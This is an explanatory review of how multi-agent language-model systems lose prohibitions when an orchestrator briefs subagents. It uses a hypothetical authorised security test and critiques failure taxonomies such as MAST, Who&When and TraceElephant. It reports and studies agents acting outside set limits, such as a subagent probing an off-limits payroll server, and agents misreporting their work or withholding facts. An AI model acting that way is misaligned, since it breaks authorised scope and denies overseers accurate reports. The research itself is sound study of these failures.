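# How multi-agent language-model systems lose task specifications at handoffs, and what that implies for intrusions run by AI agents

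## Orchestrators, subagents and what a handoff carries

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and pass the pieces to one another in writing. One agent usually receives the whole task from a person. The others work from what that agent writes to them and often never see the person's own words. If a handoff omits a requirement or prohibition, the receiving agent may do its piece well and still do something the person had ruled out.

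A large language model (LLM) reads text and produces more text. An agent is an LLM with tools and some freedom to choose its next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". When the model requests a web search, for example, ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model reads all of it before choosing its next step. The text has a maximum size, the context window, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Apart from what the model learned in training, an agent can use only the information in that window or what it looks up. Even an agent that received the full task can lose it. The lead agent in Anthropic's system saves its plan to an outside memory at the start because the software cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens.

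The orchestrator is the agent that holds the overall task, divides it and assigns the parts. A subagent gets one part, from the orchestrator or from another subagent. A handoff is any passing of work between agents, whether by message, summary, plan or file. The text the subagent receives is its brief.

A trace is the full log of a run, including every message and tool call from every agent. Traces are the main evidence on how these systems fail, but they can be hard to get. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* says that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, writes each subagent's transcript to a separate file. OpenAI's documented log format for multi-agent requests to its models encrypts the messages between agents, including briefs, so a developer can see which agent wrote to which but not what a brief left out. A separate OpenAI service for longer agent sessions saves each subagent's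 history for inspection.

### Why divide the work

The obvious reason to use subagents is speed. Anthropic's lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each uses several tools in parallel. Anthropic says these two changes together cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

Separate contexts matter at least as much. A subagent can read fifty web pages and return a paragraph without the pages ever entering the orchestrator's context window. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated instance of the model that takes a task and returns only the result. Designers also divide work to give agents specialised roles. In one of OpenAI's examples, three agents review the same change to a program, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests.

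The evidence that delegating to subagents improves results is mixed. On an internal research test, Anthropic found that a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. But its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, against about 4 times for single agents, and Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to the extra tokens. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared an orchestrator and subagents that shared one underlying model with a single agent that searched the web directly. Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and time period, and better in 10. Each question asked for only a handful of facts, which one agent can easily handle in one context window, so this is probably close to the worst case for delegation. The results still show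 that handoffs do some harm, which the benefits of delegation have to outweigh on larger tasks.

### Four arrangements

In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. For example, a planner writes for a programmer, who writes for a tester. Only the planner has read the original specification, meaning all of the task-giver's instructions. The programmer has the planner's version of it, and the tester has the programmer's version of the planner's version.

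In a star, such as Anthropic's research system, a central orchestrator directs the subagents. The orchestrator has the specification and each subagent gets a brief, so no agent is more than one rewriting away from the original. Some workflows that look like chains are really stars. When a Claude Code user asks for a reviewer and then an optimiser, the two run in sequence, but the reviewer reports back to the main agent, which has the user's words and writes both briefs.

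When subagents have subagents of their own, the agents form a tree. Anthropic allows five levels below the main conversation in Claude Code, while OpenAI sets no fixed limit on depth. Only the agent at the root has the specification, so the agents in the middle orchestrate a task they have never read in full. If the root's brief omitted a prohibition, a middle agent cannot restore it, however carefully it briefs the agents below.

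Peer agents message each other directly instead of through a central agent. If the designer gives every agent the specification at the start, they all have it. If only one agent received the task, the others learn it from messages, which may themselves be based on other messages. Products combine peer messaging with other structures. OpenAI's agents form a tree but can also write to one another, and Claude Code gives any subagent that can send messages a list of the other named agents. Anthropic doesn't let any agent's message count as the user's approval for an action that needs permission, or change a subagent's permission settings.

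### What a subagent starts with

The brief is often, but not always, all a subagent knows of the task. A Claude Code subagent, for example, starts with a fresh context, so it cannot see the user's conversation with the main agent or the files the main agent has read. It gets a standing description of its role, a delegation message in which the main agent summarises the task, and some background, which for most subagents includes the project's file of standing rules. If a user writes a prohibition into that file, most subagents receive it automatically, but if the user only types it into the conversation, the main agent has to repeat it.

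Two built-in subagents, which search code and gather material for plans, skip the rules file to save time and money. Anthropic reasons that most rules need not reach them because the main agent reads their results with the full rules in view. The user has to restate any rule that must reach them, such as an instruction to ignore a certain directory. This seems sensible because neither subagent can edit files. The same reasoning would not justify skipping the rules for a subagent that acts on the world, because the main agent would check the result only after the action.

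One can avoid the summary altogether. Claude Code has a "fork", a subagent that inherits the entire conversation, and OpenAI's orchestrator has a setting for how much of its context to pass on. The price is the clutter that separate contexts were meant to remove. (Nor does having a rule in the window guarantee that the agent will obey it, which is a different failure.)

Handoffs pass on access more reliably than the instructions for using it. In OpenAI's agent sessions, subagents inherit the main agent's connections to outside services, the credentials for those services, and the list of tools it may use. A limit built into the tool list therefore passes down automatically, but the orchestrator has to repeat any limit that is stated only in the task.

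### What goes wrong when briefs are vague

Anthropic's account of its research system is useful because the company describes its own mistakes. Anthropic says each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries. The early orchestrator provided much less. One brief amounted to an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

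Early agents also searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, or kept working when they already had enough. To fix this, Anthropic wrote effort rules into the prompts: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents only for complex research.

These are anecdotes, with no count of how often each fault occurred. Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified such failures systematically in their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), and other researchers have measured loss at handoffs. All four items on Anthropic's list help a subagent do its part without interfering with the others. In context, "task boundaries" means which subagent researches what. The list includes no prohibitions that apply to every agent. That omission is reasonable for a system that reads web pages, but a developer who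 copied the list for a riskier job would be missing those prohibitions.

A brief can also be clear but wrong. Stojanovska and colleagues asked GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, without saying that it was a book. GPT-5 wrongly guessed that the title referred to a Lord Huron song and briefed its subagent to find the song's release year, without marking this as a guess. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song.

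Information also gets lost when subagents report back. In the same experiments, a subagent could not open a World Bank page that blocked automated visitors and did not mention this in its answer, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block. To limit such losses, Anthropic suggests that subagents save their output to files and return a reference, instead of passing everything through the lead agent in a "game of telephone".

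### The three parts of a specification

Suppose a firm authorises a security test of its own web servers and gives the job to an orchestrator. The firm supplies a list of the servers, forbids any contact with the payroll server or anything a supplier owns, and requires the agents to ask before they touch any machine not on the list.

The objective is to find and report weaknesses in the listed servers. The restrictions are the two prohibitions, on the payroll server and on suppliers' property. The last part is the conditions for stopping or asking, here the rule about unlisted machines. It overlaps somewhat with the restrictions, since a rule to ask first also forbids an action until the answer comes. Together these parts set the scope of the test, meaning the systems the agents are authorised to touch.

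The orchestrator now briefs four subagents. One lists the web servers, a second examines the public shop, a third examines the staff portal, and the last writes the report. Suppose the staff portal exchanges data with the payroll server, and the shop sends its payments through a supplier's machine. The orchestrator might give the portal subagent a brief of a few lines, telling it to examine the staff portal for weaknesses, leave the shop to another agent, and return a list of findings in order of severity.

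This brief looks complete. It has an objective, a format and a boundary, and the subagent can carry it out without knowing that the payroll server is off limits. A missing restriction is therefore harder to notice than a missing part of the objective. If the orchestrator had forgotten to name the portal, the subagent could not have started, or would have returned something visibly useless, like the duplicated research on chips. But the subagent doesn't need the restriction to produce a good list of findings, and the list might even be longer without it.

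There is reason to expect even a careful orchestrator to leave out the prohibition on the payroll server. An orchestrator that divides a task by subject will tend to give each subagent only the material relevant to its part, since a separate context is meant to spare the subagent what it does not need. Because the firm has put the payroll server off limits, no subagent is assigned to it, and the prohibition looks irrelevant to all of them.

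An orchestrator can copy a restriction word for word and still leave out information the subagent needs to follow it. "Do not touch the payroll server" names one machine, so the orchestrator can simply copy it. "Do not touch anything a supplier owns" describes a class, so a subagent can apply it only if it can tell who owns what. The subagent can't follow the rule about unlisted machines without the list, but a brief that contained all three rules and no list would look complete on a quick reading.

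A subagent with an incomplete brief may still stay in bounds. It may never come near the payroll server, or it may guess that a firm would not want a payroll machine disturbed. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. A subagent that follows this might well stop and ask when it finds the connection from the portal, but a short, confidently worded brief gives it little reason to think anything is unclear.

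A subagent also needs someone to ask. In Anthropic's research system of 2025, the lead agent waited for a batch of subagents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime, so a subagent with a question would have had to end its work and return the question as its result. Newer systems make asking easier. OpenAI's agents can message one another during a run, and Claude Code shows the user a subagent's permission requests along with the subagent's name. But those requests depend on the permission settings, not on the firm's list. An unlisted machine would reliably trigger a request only if somebody built the list into the settings, and the request would then no longer depend on what the orchestrator wrote in the handoff.

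## How the studies of multi-agent failure collected and classified their cases

The invented example of the firm with the payroll server shows how an orchestrator could drop a prohibition, but to find out whether orchestrators do so, somebody has to read traces of real runs and decide what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made what they describe as the first systematic attempt at this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which produced MAST. They wanted a general list of failures and were not looking for lost restrictions in particular, which limits what we can learn about handoffs from their labels.

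### The traces behind MAST

Cemri and colleagues began with just over 150 traces from five systems. MetaGPT imitates a software company run as an assembly line, so its agents form a chain. ChatDev also imitates a software company, but its agents (among them a chief executive, a programmer and a tester) talk in pairs, phase by phase. Both had to write small programs such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Sudoku, from a set of 30 problems that the researchers meant to be fairly easy. HyperAgent, in which a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code, worked on bugs from real software projects. For AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday services such as mail and music, the researchers built their own star-shaped system. A supervisor received the user's task and login details, and one agent per service had to ask the supervisor for whatever it lacked. The researchers ran AG2, a toolkit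 for building conversations between agents, on mathematical word problems.

Handoffs occur throughout this material. HyperAgent's planner, for example, writes its messages in two fixed fields, one for background and one for the request, so each message is a clear example of a brief. Restrictions are probably much rarer, judging by the tasks. A request for a chess program includes many requirements, but no list of machines the programmer must not touch. Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run that does not achieve the task's intended objectives. Under that definition, a run that ignored a prohibition but still delivered a working program might not count as a failure, although one mode on their final list covers violated constraints.

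MAST does not include closed commercial products. The researchers tried Manus, a general-purpose agent platform, and judged 60% of its programs correct, but could not get the full traces they needed for labelling. MAST therefore describes open-source systems, many of them running GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models their makers have since replaced several times.

Six annotators with experience of agent systems used grounded theory, a qualitative research method in which researchers draw categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. An annotator attaches a short description to a stretch of a trace, keeps notes on it, and compares each new description with the earlier ones (open coding). The team continued until further traces produced no new kinds of fault, then grouped the descriptions into failure modes.

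The annotators started without a list of failure types, so they didn't find lost specifications merely because a theory predicted them. But open coding favours faults that are visible in the log. A repeated step appears there, but to notice that an orchestrator left a requirement out of a brief, an annotator has to remember the original task well. The annotators had little time to read that carefully. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent somewhat more than 20 hours coding them. If the six split the traces evenly, each trace got around 48 minutes, or five lines a second. They must have skimmed, and faster still if several people read each trace.

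### What the agreement scores show

To check whether different people would apply the list of failure modes consistently, three of the annotators independently marked each mode as present or absent in the same five traces, then measured their agreement using Cohen's kappa.

Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what luck would produce. Write $p_o$ for the share of judgements on which they agree, and $p_e$ for the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them marks a mode as present. Then

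$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The correction matters a lot here because most modes are absent from most traces. Five traces and 14 modes make 70 boxes to tick. Suppose two annotators each tick ten. If they ticked at random, they would agree on about 76% of the boxes, mostly because both left them empty ($p_e = (1/7)^2 + (6/7)^2 \approx 0.755$). If nine of their ten ticks coincide, they agree on 68 of the 70 boxes and kappa is $(0.971 - 0.755)/(1 - 0.755) \approx 0.88$. If only four coincide, they still agree on 58 boxes, or 83%, but kappa drops to 0.30.

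In the first round, the three annotators in Cemri and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.24. Kappa measures agreement between two people, so the scores given here are averages over the pairs of annotators. The annotators then argued over the five traces and redefined, split, merged and deleted failure modes until all three agreed. They used the revised list to label five new traces, one from each system, and kappa rose to 0.92. On another five traces, it was 0.84. By the convention the researchers cite, anything above 0.8 is strong agreement.

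Using fresh traces each time was right, since agreement on traces they had already argued over would have meant nothing. But the samples are tiny. In the example above, one fewer shared tick lowers kappa from 0.88 to 0.77, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.84 may reflect only one or two boxes ticked differently. The headline figure in an earlier version of the work was 0.88 on 15 traces. That is exactly the mean of 0.92 and 0.84, so it appears to exclude the first round and be based on only ten traces.

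Ten traces can't contain many examples of a rare mode. If information withholding never appeared in them, the annotators' agreement that it was absent doesn't test whether they would recognise it. This matters because information withholding is one of the modes closest to a brief that leaves something out. The three annotators had also spent about ten hours between them settling disagreements, so their later agreement shows only that people who wrote the definitions together can apply them alike. An outsider might not apply them the same way, and all three annotators could have overlooked the same omission.

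The researchers then tried the list on two systems they had not used to build it: Magentic-One, which arranges its web-browsing and file-reading agents in a star, and OpenManus, which arranges its agents in a hierarchy. Without further changes to the definitions, the annotators' agreement score was 0.79. This lower score is probably more convincing than the earlier ones, because the researchers could easily have fitted the definitions to quirks of the original five systems.

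### Fourteen modes and a renamed category

The numbers in this table are the ones Cemri and colleagues use.

| System design issues | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 2.1 Conversation reset | 3.1 Premature termination |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 3.2 No or incomplete verification |
| 1.3 Step repetition | 2.3 Task derailment | 3.3 Incorrect verification |
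| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | 2.4 Information withholding | |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | |
| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | |

The earlier version also had 14 modes in three categories, but it called the first category "specification issues" and based its percentages on a little over 200 traces. The current version calls that category "system design issues" and adds MAST-Data, a dataset of 1,642 traces from seven systems. A MAST percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version it comes from.

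The old name was misleading because a reader could easily take the category's share of failures for the share caused by bad or lost specifications. Two of the category's five modes concern an agent that disobeys a specification, and another covers repeated steps. The new name is also imperfect, because the system's design isn't obviously at fault when an agent disobeys a clear instruction. Cemri and colleagues argue that the design of roles and workflows often causes such disobedience, but they allow that a poor user request or a weak model may be responsible instead, so a reader can't tell the cause from the label.

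The bigger limitation for studying handoffs is that annotators record whether a failure mode occurs anywhere in a trace, not how often. If an orchestrator writes twenty briefs and drops a requirement from one of them, an annotator who notices gives the trace the same mark as if all twenty had lost the requirement. There is also no single mode for a handoff that loses information. Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information looks much the same in a trace whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the software lost part of the conversation.

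### A language model as annotator

Cemri and colleagues had 1,642 traces, too many to read by hand, so they used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, to classify them with a prompt that defined the failure modes. When the prompt also contained worked examples, o1 agreed with the human experts on 94% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, kappa was 0.58.

The 94% is high partly because the experts left most boxes empty, which also raised the chance agreement above. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall was 0.77, meaning that o1 found 77% of the faults the experts had marked. Precision was 0.83, so about one in six of the faults it reported was one the experts had not marked. Together, the three figures imply that the experts ticked roughly 16% of the boxes, so a program that never ticked any would have matched them on about 84%.

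Because the misses and false alarms partly cancel, o1 would report about 92% as many faults as the experts on these figures. The total for a large dataset may therefore be nearly right even though many individual labels are wrong. Counts for individual modes may be less accurate, because the published scores cover all 14 modes together and o1 could do much worse on a rare or subtle one without much effect on them. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between modes with similar symptoms and warn that an automatic annotator may confuse them. There is also no reason to think o1 corrects for what the experts missed. If the experts tended to overlook omitted requirements while skimming, a model that reproduced their labels would overlook them too and still score well.

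### Which agent, and at which step

A MAST label identifies the kind of fault that occurred, but not which agent committed it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to identify the agent responsible. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. That count overstates the systems' variety, because 126 of them come from a single program, CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each question. The other system is Magentic-One. All the tasks are questions from two public benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench.

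Zhang and colleagues define the culprit by asking what would have saved the run. Let $\tau$ be the run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one, let the run continue correctly from there, and call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The error is decisive if this turns failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest takes the blame:

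$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : Z(\tau) = 1,\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\}, \qquad (i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t$$

This rule handles a lossy handoff fairly well. Suppose the orchestrator leaves a requirement out of its brief at step 3 and the subagent does the wrong job at step 4. Correcting either step would save the run, and the rule selects the brief. But the label records only the agent and the step, so it would be the same, "orchestrator, step 3", if the orchestrator had misread the question or picked the wrong subagent. The annotators also wrote down their reasons in plain language, so someone could use those to identify the omissions.

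Three experts made the judgements from the logs, which took 84 hours in all. The judgements were difficult because an annotator has to imagine how a run would otherwise have gone, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, then checked some of one another's work. The final labels therefore look more certain than the first judgements were.

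The researchers then asked language models to do the same job. Their best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and their best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time, both averaged over four settings with GPT-4o. The first method shows the model the whole log at once. It found the right step only about 9% of the time, below the 12% or so expected from guessing. The second method shows the log one step at a time and stops at the first apparent mistake. It named the right agent only 32% of the time. Seeing the whole log seems to help a model identify the responsible agent, but it makes the exact step harder to find. Combining the methods on the Magentic-One logs gave 57% accuracy for the agent and 12% for the step.

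In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) think much of the difficulty comes from the logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it was given, so a reader may see the orchestrator's message without knowing what else was in the subagent's context, or whether the software altered the message on the way. They estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, stores the full input to every step. It has 220 failed runs: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One, and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-using parts they treat as separate components.

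In the researchers' main test, GPT-4o could look up any step in the complete trace, and it named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they hid the inputs, accuracy fell to 56% and 19%, which is good evidence that explaining what an agent did often requires knowing what it received. The best method was slightly more accurate, at 66.7% for the agent and 33.3% for the step. It picked up to three suspect steps, re-ran the system with each one corrected, and checked the effect over the next three steps.

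Automatic attribution now finds the right agent about two-thirds of the time and the right step about one-third of the time, if the model is given the correct answer to the task or told whether the finished code passed its tests. Without that information, the best method found the right agent 60.6% of the time and the right step 27.6% of the time. The newest models Chen and colleagues tested date from 2025, and stronger ones may well do better.

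Chen and colleagues divided the decisive errors in Magentic-One into three equal groups, from earliest to latest. Attribution found the right step for 52% of the late errors, 19% of the middle ones and 8% of the early ones. They suggest that early mistakes, such as dividing the task badly or assigning a part wrongly, show up only when something fails later. The orchestrator makes those mistakes, and a requirement missing from its brief would presumably be just as hard to trace. Orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18% to 29% of the failures, depending on the system. That range includes every kind of planning error, so it doesn't measure how often a brief left something out.

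The two benchmarks can also attribute the same failure to different agents. In Who&When, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable, and if a later agent was responsible for catching the mistake, they attribute the failure to that agent. If the example of the incomplete brief also included a reviewer who should have compared the result with the original task, the failure would be attributed to the orchestrator in Who&When and to the reviewer in TraceElephant. Both answers are reasonable for someone repairing the system, but because the rules differ, the two datasets should not be added together to count bad briefs.

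The three TraceElephant annotators had moderate to good agreement before discussion, scoring 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle more than two people. It is unclear how many traces these scores cover, because the researchers also say they divided the traces among the annotators. Agreement was lower than MAST's on a similar scale, which is unsurprising when annotators must choose one step out of dozens.

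TraceElephant comes closest of these datasets to what a study of handoffs would need. Chen and colleagues say that recorded inputs make it possible to distinguish failures caused by missing or altered information from those caused by an agent's own reasoning. Without collecting new runs, an annotator could go through each handoff in the 176 multi-agent failures, compare the task with what the next agent received, and mark what was missing.

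### Other taxonomies, and runs that succeeded

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal and colleagues, 2024) is about communication between a person and an agent. Cemri and colleagues distinguish it from their own work, which studies agents once they are running by themselves. This distinction affects which lost restrictions count as handoff failures. If the firm forgets to tell the orchestrator about the payroll server, no handoff between agents has lost anything, though the result may look identical.

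*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier work. It describes TRAIL (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) as a set of 148 traces containing 841 errors, classified under three headings: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. A lost requirement might come under planning and coordination, but so might many other errors. The survey also covers Aegis (Kong and colleagues, 2025), which has 9,533 traces and uses errors that the researchers inserted themselves. This approach looks promising for studying handoffs, because a researcher who deletes a requirement from a brief knows exactly where it was lost.

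Pitre and colleagues' own taxonomy, from October 2026, is about communication and at first seems the most relevant. They ran groups of three to seven agents on medical, financial, programming and other questions, and kept 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and ended in a wrong answer. Language models did most of the classifying. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each debate and proposed descriptions of what had gone wrong, and software grouped the descriptions under six broad headings, from reasoning to error recovery. The researchers had chosen these headings beforehand, so their search was less open than the one behind MAST.

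The human check was much larger than MAST's. Three annotators each read 200 of the failed debates and described the errors in their own words before seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of its detailed labels. The annotators then applied the labels, and any two annotators' sets overlapped by about 73% (82% for the six broad headings). Compared with the humans' final labels, the automatic labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84 for the detailed labels and 0.91 for the broad headings.

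But in these debates, every agent answers the question independently in the first round and then sees the others' answers and explanations, so no orchestrator has to rewrite the question for agents that never saw it. The taxonomy includes a label for poor information sharing, which applies to only 29 of the 3,211 debates. Most of these debates had no delegated task from which information could be lost, so the low count doesn't show that handoffs rarely lose information. The units of analysis are the debate and the round, and Pitre and colleagues say that their material does not fully cover software-development agents or agents that work together through files.

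Their comparison with successful debates is more useful because it applies to all the studies here. They took 500 debates that had reached the right answer and had a model list any errors without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors and misuse of evidence were about as common in the successes as in the failures. The failed debates differed in that the agents did not recover, for example because they kept to a wrong reading of the question after being corrected. A fault label on a failed run, whether from this taxonomy or from MAST, is therefore weak evidence that the fault caused the failure.

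The wording of the instructions also affected the results. The prompt for failed debates was worded as if something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones allowed the model to return an empty list. Communication errors appeared more common in the successful debates, at 34.6% against 18.4% in the failed ones. Pitre and colleagues attribute this mostly to the difference in prompts and interpret only the large gaps. That seems the right response. The result also suggests that an annotator who knows a run failed will read it differently.

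Even the division into successes and failures depends on the scoring. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ran more than a dozen published multi-agent methods on common benchmarks and scored the answers in several ways. On a set of mathematics problems, one method, AgentVerse, scored 79.0% when a language model compared the meaning of its answers with the correct ones, and 25.6% when a simple rule compared the text. The language-model scoring agreed with human judges over 98% of the time, while the best rule agreed with them only 65% of the time. A study that used the text-comparison rule to collect only failed runs would have included many correct answers in the wrong format, and its annotators would have tried to identify the agent that caused each of these supposed failures.

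## Disobeyed specifications, lost history and role confusion told apart

When a subagent does something the task-giver ruled out, several MAST labels could apply. The labels sound more distinct than their one-sentence definitions make them, so annotators have to rely heavily on the examples that Cemri and colleagues publish with the definitions.

### Disobeying the task, disobeying the role, losing the history

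Disobeyed task specification (1.1) is a "failure to adhere to the specified constraints or requirements of a given task". A program without a requested feature and an agent that touches a forbidden machine would get the same label. In practice, the label also covers requirements nobody wrote down. In one run marked 1.1, MetaGPT had to implement chess, but its code included movement rules only for pawns and a placeholder comment for the other pieces. The task-giver hadn't listed the knight's moves because "chess" implies them.

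The main example of 1.1 is a Wordle program. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard version with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote a program with a fixed word list. They then asked for a version "without having a fixed word bank" that would pick a new word at random each day. ChatDev used a fixed list again and made some new errors.

The published ChatDev prompts for the programmer, reviewer, tester, chief executive and chief technology officer all include the customer's task. So the programmer almost certainly had the words about the word bank in its context window and wrote the list anyway, and the requirement probably wasn't lost on its way from the executive who took the order. The requirement is also awkward, since a program without a word list must get its words elsewhere, and a fixed list is the easiest way to get a game that runs.

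Disobeyed role specification (1.2) is a "failure to adhere to the defined responsibilities and constraints of an assigned role", which may lead one agent to behave like another. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitoring system for teams of agents, explains it as departing from assigned responsibilities or confusing roles. In the example from Cemri and colleagues, a ChatDev product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent, in some runs before the two had dealt with all the constraints. This counts as 1.2 because the product officer was not entitled to end the discussion alone. If the program then failed to meet the neglected constraints, an annotator could reasonably add 1.1.

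But the chief executive's original prompt does not specify who may end a conversation. The researchers specified this only when they revised the prompts. The product officer may have broken a rule that nobody had clearly stated, so "disobey" is a rather strong word.

Loss of conversation history (1.4) is "unexpected context truncation, disregarding recent interaction history and reverting to an antecedent conversational state". The appendix example comes from HyperAgent, which was fixing a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The test code needed the lightgbm package, which wasn't installed. The executor, the subagent that runs code, noticed this and substituted a scikit-learn model. It then repaired the scikit-learn installation, ran the modified test, and told the planner that lightgbm was still missing and had to be installed, as if it had never made the substitution.

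In this example, the executor lost recent information and reverted to older information. A restriction is usually lost because the user states it at the start and, as the run grows long, the software cuts or summarises the oldest text. The words "context truncation" cover that case, but the rest of the definition does not. Solomon and colleagues read the mode more broadly, as truncating or overwriting earlier context, which would fit a lost restriction better. The published part of the log also doesn't establish that the software truncated anything, because a model that had the whole history in its window but overlooked the substitution could have written the same message.

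### Modes with similar symptoms

In a conversation reset (2.1), an agent unexpectedly starts the dialogue over and may lose its progress. HyperAgent's planner did this when it repeated its opening analysis of a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib word for word. An agent that loses history instead carries on from an outdated point. A reset could bring back a forgotten restriction if the agent starts again from the user's own words.

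Failure to ask for clarification (2.2) applies only when something is visibly unclear or incomplete. In AppWorld, a user wanted every song in his Spotify playlists rated five stars, and the Spotify agent asked the supervisor for an access token. An agent then used the account password as the token instead of asking what was needed. If a brief omits the payroll server, the label fits only if something else, such as the server's name, should have raised a doubt.

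Task derailment (2.3) means straying from the objective. In one example, AG2's agents had to work out how much a man spent at a market. They correctly reached $4,500, but then subtracted it from the $10,000 in his pocket and answered $5,500, the amount he had left. A subagent that examines the payroll server for weaknesses has broken a restriction but has not derailed, because it is still pursuing the objective of finding weaknesses.

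An agent that ignores another's input (2.5) has received the information but does not use it. In a mathematics exercise, one agent calculated that a painter needed 14 more hours. It then read another agent's answer of 49, agreed in its review that 49 was correct, and still gave 14 as its final answer.

Information withholding (2.4) occurs when an agent fails to share important information that could affect another agent's decisions. In AppWorld, the phone agent did not tell the supervisor the required username format, and the supervisor did not ask for it, which would fit 2.2. The logins failed repeatedly, and the task failed. Here a subagent needed to pass information up to its orchestrator, whereas an orchestrator has to pass a restriction down to its subagents.

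These distinctions are hard to apply consistently, even for the researchers who defined them. In three similar appendix examples from HyperAgent, the navigator, a subagent that searches code, works out a possible fix but does not tell the planner. Cemri and colleagues use one example to illustrate disobeying the role specification (1.2) and information withholding (2.4). They use another to illustrate 1.2, step repetition and conversation reset, but not 2.4. The third illustrates only reasoning-action mismatch (2.6), because the navigator's report differed from its conclusion. The headings may not list every label these traces received. But the researchers cite the same appendix when describing the worked examples in o1's prompt, so o1's labels may be inconsistent in the same way.

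### No label for a restriction lost on the way down

The literal definition of 2.4 covers an orchestrator that leaves the payroll prohibition out of a brief, because the orchestrator knows the prohibition, which is important and would affect what the subagent does. But 2.4 also covers the phone agent leaving out the username format, so a count of 2.4 failures wouldn't show how many prohibitions had been lost. The definition also doesn't cover a brief that presents the prohibition as a mild suggestion, because the orchestrator did share something.

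The phrase "a given task" makes 1.1 ambiguous. If it means the user's task, 1.1 applies whenever a lost restriction leads to a violation, whatever the cause. If it means the part an agent was given, 1.1 does not apply to a subagent that follows a defective brief exactly. On either reading, 1.1 does not cover cases where the handoff dropped a restriction but the subagent happened not to violate it.

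*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to labelling loss at a handoff. The researchers studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, each with its own files and credentials. One of their 20 failure modes is scope distortion, which applies when "a downstream delegation or filing omits, changes, or broadens a material constraint" that it inherited. Their examples are price ceilings, caps on renewal prices, and approval requirements. They name 1.1 as the nearest MAST mode and call their own a sharper form of it. Scope distortion improves on 1.1 in an important way, because an annotator can find the fault in the delegation itself, without checking whether the recipient obeyed. But the mode combines omission with alteration, and the researchers, who relied heavily on automatic tagging,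 make no claim about how often it occurs.

Even with this mode available, the choice of label isn't obvious. In one transcript from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a coordinator asked a legal specialist about a discount and learned that it was approved on conditions, including a 7% cap on renewals. The coordinator never passed the record to the agent managing the customer database, and the final entry failed the check on those terms. They use this to illustrate "delegation without integration", although it also looks like a restriction lost between the coordinator and the database agent.

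They also argue that lost history and conversation resets require a shared process and do not arise when every agent has its own context. That seems too strong, because an agent with a private context can still lose part of it during a long run.

Other researchers have stretched MAST's labels to fit what they found. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to reach a consensus and settled near a midpoint. It names 2.4 as the closest mode, but says the match isn't clean, and describes 2.4 as agents interpreting the same target differently. In MAST, 2.4 means withholding information, which is a very different failure, so two studies that both report 2.4 may not be describing the same thing.

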